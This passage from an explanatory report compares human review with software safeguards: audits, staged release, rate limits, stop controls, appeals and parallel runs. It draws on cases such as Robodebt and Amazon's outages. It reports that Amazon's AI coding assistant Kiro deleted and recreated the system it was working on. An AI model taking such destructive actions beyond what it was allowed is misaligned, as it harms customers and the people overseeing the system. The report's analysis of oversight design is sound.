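Errors in small groups are also easy to miss. If the 300 items are spread evenly over ten languages, each language has only 30. Finding no errors in those 30 shows only that the error rate in that language is probably below about 10%. A platform that wants to know how well its software handles Swahili has to draw a separate sample of Swahili posts.

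The biggest weakness of sample audits is that they tend to miss rare, severe errors. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is a disaster, such as leaving up a post in which someone announces a suicide. A sample of 300 decisions has only a 3% chance of including at least one. To have a 95% chance, auditors would need to review about 30,000, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. A system that makes a million decisions a month would make about 100 of these errors in that time. An organization can partly address this by auditing high-stakes decisions more heavily, but only if it knows in advance which ones those are.

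Even a good audit doesn't stop a release by itself, as the Washington Post's podcasts showed. An audit is much more useful if managers agree beforehand on an error rate that will stop the release.

### Starting small, with a way to stop

Human reviewers worked slowly, which limited how many errors a system could make before anyone noticed. Software can impose that limit more reliably. In a staged release, a new system starts with a small share of the work and gets more only if its results are good. A rate limit caps how much the system can do in a day or week.

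If Australia had capped Robodebt at 200 letters a week, the 60,000 errors in the earlier example would have been 600. The cap would have taken almost no work to program, but it would have delayed the savings the government had promised.

RADAR has several such limits. An AI tool that makes routine changes must first go 60 days without causing an incident. A daily cap, which ranges from 10 to 2,000, then limits how many of its changes can go live. Approved changes from these tools wait for a set period before they take effect, so a person can still reject them. Staff can also pause the automation for any type of change that causes a safety incident.

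Staged release works best when errors show up quickly. A broken checkout page produces complaints within minutes, so an hour at 1% of traffic may be enough. A wrongful accusation of fraud may take months to come to light, especially if the letter went to an old address, so an agency that expands after two weeks without complaints has learned very little. Rare errors can also stay hidden in a small first stage, as they do in a small sample.

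A stop control also has to work, unlike the deletions that MSN's software could override, and using it must not count against anyone.

Software can shut a system down automatically when a number crosses a limit, for example when complaints double in a day. This is faster than waiting for a manager, who could also be talked out of it. But it works only for harms that somebody thought to measure. An automatic trigger would not have stopped MSN's poll on Lilie James's death, because the poll was working as designed.

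### The sign-off that Amazon says it didn't require

Amazon's outages in late 2025 and early 2026 show how hard it can be to tell from outside whether a company has restored human review. In December 2025, a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding assistant, make changes, and that it deleted and recreated the system it was working on. Amazon instead blamed badly configured access controls and said any tool could have caused the same problem, but it still added mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

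In March 2026, shoppers on Amazon's website couldn't check out or see prices for nearly six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this was one of four severe incidents in a single week. The *Financial Times* obtained a briefing note for a meeting about the site's reliability, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors behind a recent trend of incidents. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on such changes.

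On March 11, Amazon publicly rebutted the newspaper for the second time in three weeks, as Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* points out. Amazon said that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI at all. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*).

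The note and the denial may both be accurate, if a manager proposed the sign-off and the company never made it a rule. But Amazon seems to have slowed some changes. NDTV, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, reports that the company announced a 90-day "code safety reset" with "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of its store.

It is unclear how much a sign-off would have helped. In the one incident that Amazon links to AI, a senior engineer could have caught the mistake if they knew that the wiki was out of date, but otherwise might well have approved it. Correcting the wiki would have removed the cause. Amazon also says that its systems let an engineering team's error have a wider impact than it should have. Limiting how far one change can spread would protect customers whatever caused the mistake.

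Sign-offs also need people with time to do them properly. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, while encouraging its engineers to use AI tools that can produce more code to check. Several engineers told the *Financial Times* that their teams were handling more incidents because of job cuts, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the outages. A senior engineer who has to approve twice as many changes a day could soon be approving them without properly checking them.

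### Appeals as an alarm

Appeals correct few individual errors because most people never appeal, but they are much better at revealing a faulty rule. If a rule has produced 100 wrongful accusations and 5% of the accused appeal, the agency receives five appeals about the same fault and can check the rule without waiting for the other 95 people to complain.

Michigan and Australia received far more than five appeals, but treated each as a dispute about one person's money. A better procedure would pause the rule after a few successful appeals on the same ground and recheck every case it had affected. The person who can order the pause should not belong to the team that runs the system, because that team has the most to lose by admitting the mistake.

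Software can help by grouping similar complaints, which a caseworker who handles one file at a time might not connect. Having another AI decide the appeals is riskier, because it may repeat the first one's mistake. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% would have gotten none.

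Appeals also depend on someone noticing the harm, and an applicant may never learn that software misread their résumé. Reports from users and staff can fill some of this gap, but only if a person reads them, which didn't happen when the Scottish councillor reported the fake video of herself to Meta.

### Running both systems before the cut

The safest time to find out what reviewers catch is before dismissing them. An organization can run the new system on the same items as the old one and act only on the old one's decisions. The Spanish mammography trial also ran two processes side by side.

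Suppose a company tries this on 5,000 items. The old software and its reviewers let errors through in 50 of them, the new system gets 100 wrong, and 30 items are wrong in both. The two disagree on 90 items. Experts who judge only those 90, without knowing which system gave which answer, will find that the new system was wrong in 70 and the old process in 20. They can then assess how serious the 70 errors introduced by the switch would be. To find the 30 shared errors, they have to audit some of the items on which the two agree.

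A parallel run costs more than either system alone, and it can still miss some of what reviewers do. If a caseworker phones an employer and then drops the case, the record may show only that the two systems disagreed. The organization should ask reviewers to note why they changed something and whom they contacted. A parallel run also can't show how outsiders will react once the reviewers are gone. For example, a publisher of junk articles may flood a news site only after it discovers that no editor is watching.

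After cutting reviewers, a company can still send a random 2% of items through the old process and compare the results to see when the new system gets worse. At 10,000 items a week, that is 200 items, or about 17 hours of work at five minutes each. The sample also gives the remaining reviewers regular practice on ordinary cases, which may keep their skills from fading.

### Which functions has software restored?

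The table gives a judgment on each of the nine functions, based on these designs and the cases described earlier.

| Function | Closest substitute | How much it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting speed | Rate limits and staged release | Well |
| Detecting errors | A second AI, with people checking doubtful items | Well where a test or a record can settle the question, otherwise in part |
| Obtaining missing information | Access to databases and tools | In part: good for recorded facts, poor for facts that someone has to ask for |
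| Judging context and taste | A language model that applies written rules | In part: weakest on new meanings and cases the rules didn't foresee |
| Noticing patterns and warning others | Software that groups similar errors and complaints | In part: it can find a pattern, but somebody has to act on it |
| Producing corrections | Sample audits | In part: people still supply the trusted answers, but far fewer of them |
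| Vetting sources | A list of approved sources | In part: software can enforce the list, but people have had to decide who belongs on it |
| Holding the authority to stop | Automatic triggers | In part: a person has had to stop harms that nobody had planned for |
| Being answerable | None so far | Has needed a person |

The rating for error detection is the most likely to improve. AI reviewers already find bugs that engineers miss, and the models keep getting better. But if the models also become more alike, the remaining errors will be the ones a second AI is least likely to catch.

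Vetting sources may be easier to automate than the table suggests. An AI could check who owns a site, how long it has existed and whether its articles closely match those of other outlets. These checks might have exposed BNN and Race Track. The evidence so far is discouraging mainly because companies have seldom tried to automate vetting. MSN's software had no effective way to keep such publishers out, and Amazon's AI tool relied on an outdated wiki.

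Being answerable is different because better software can't provide it. An AI can explain a decision politely at any hour, which would have helped the people in Michigan whose calls went unanswered. But it can't lose its job or face a royal commission if the decision was wrong. Someone at the agency still has to take responsibility for the accusation and have the power to withdraw it.
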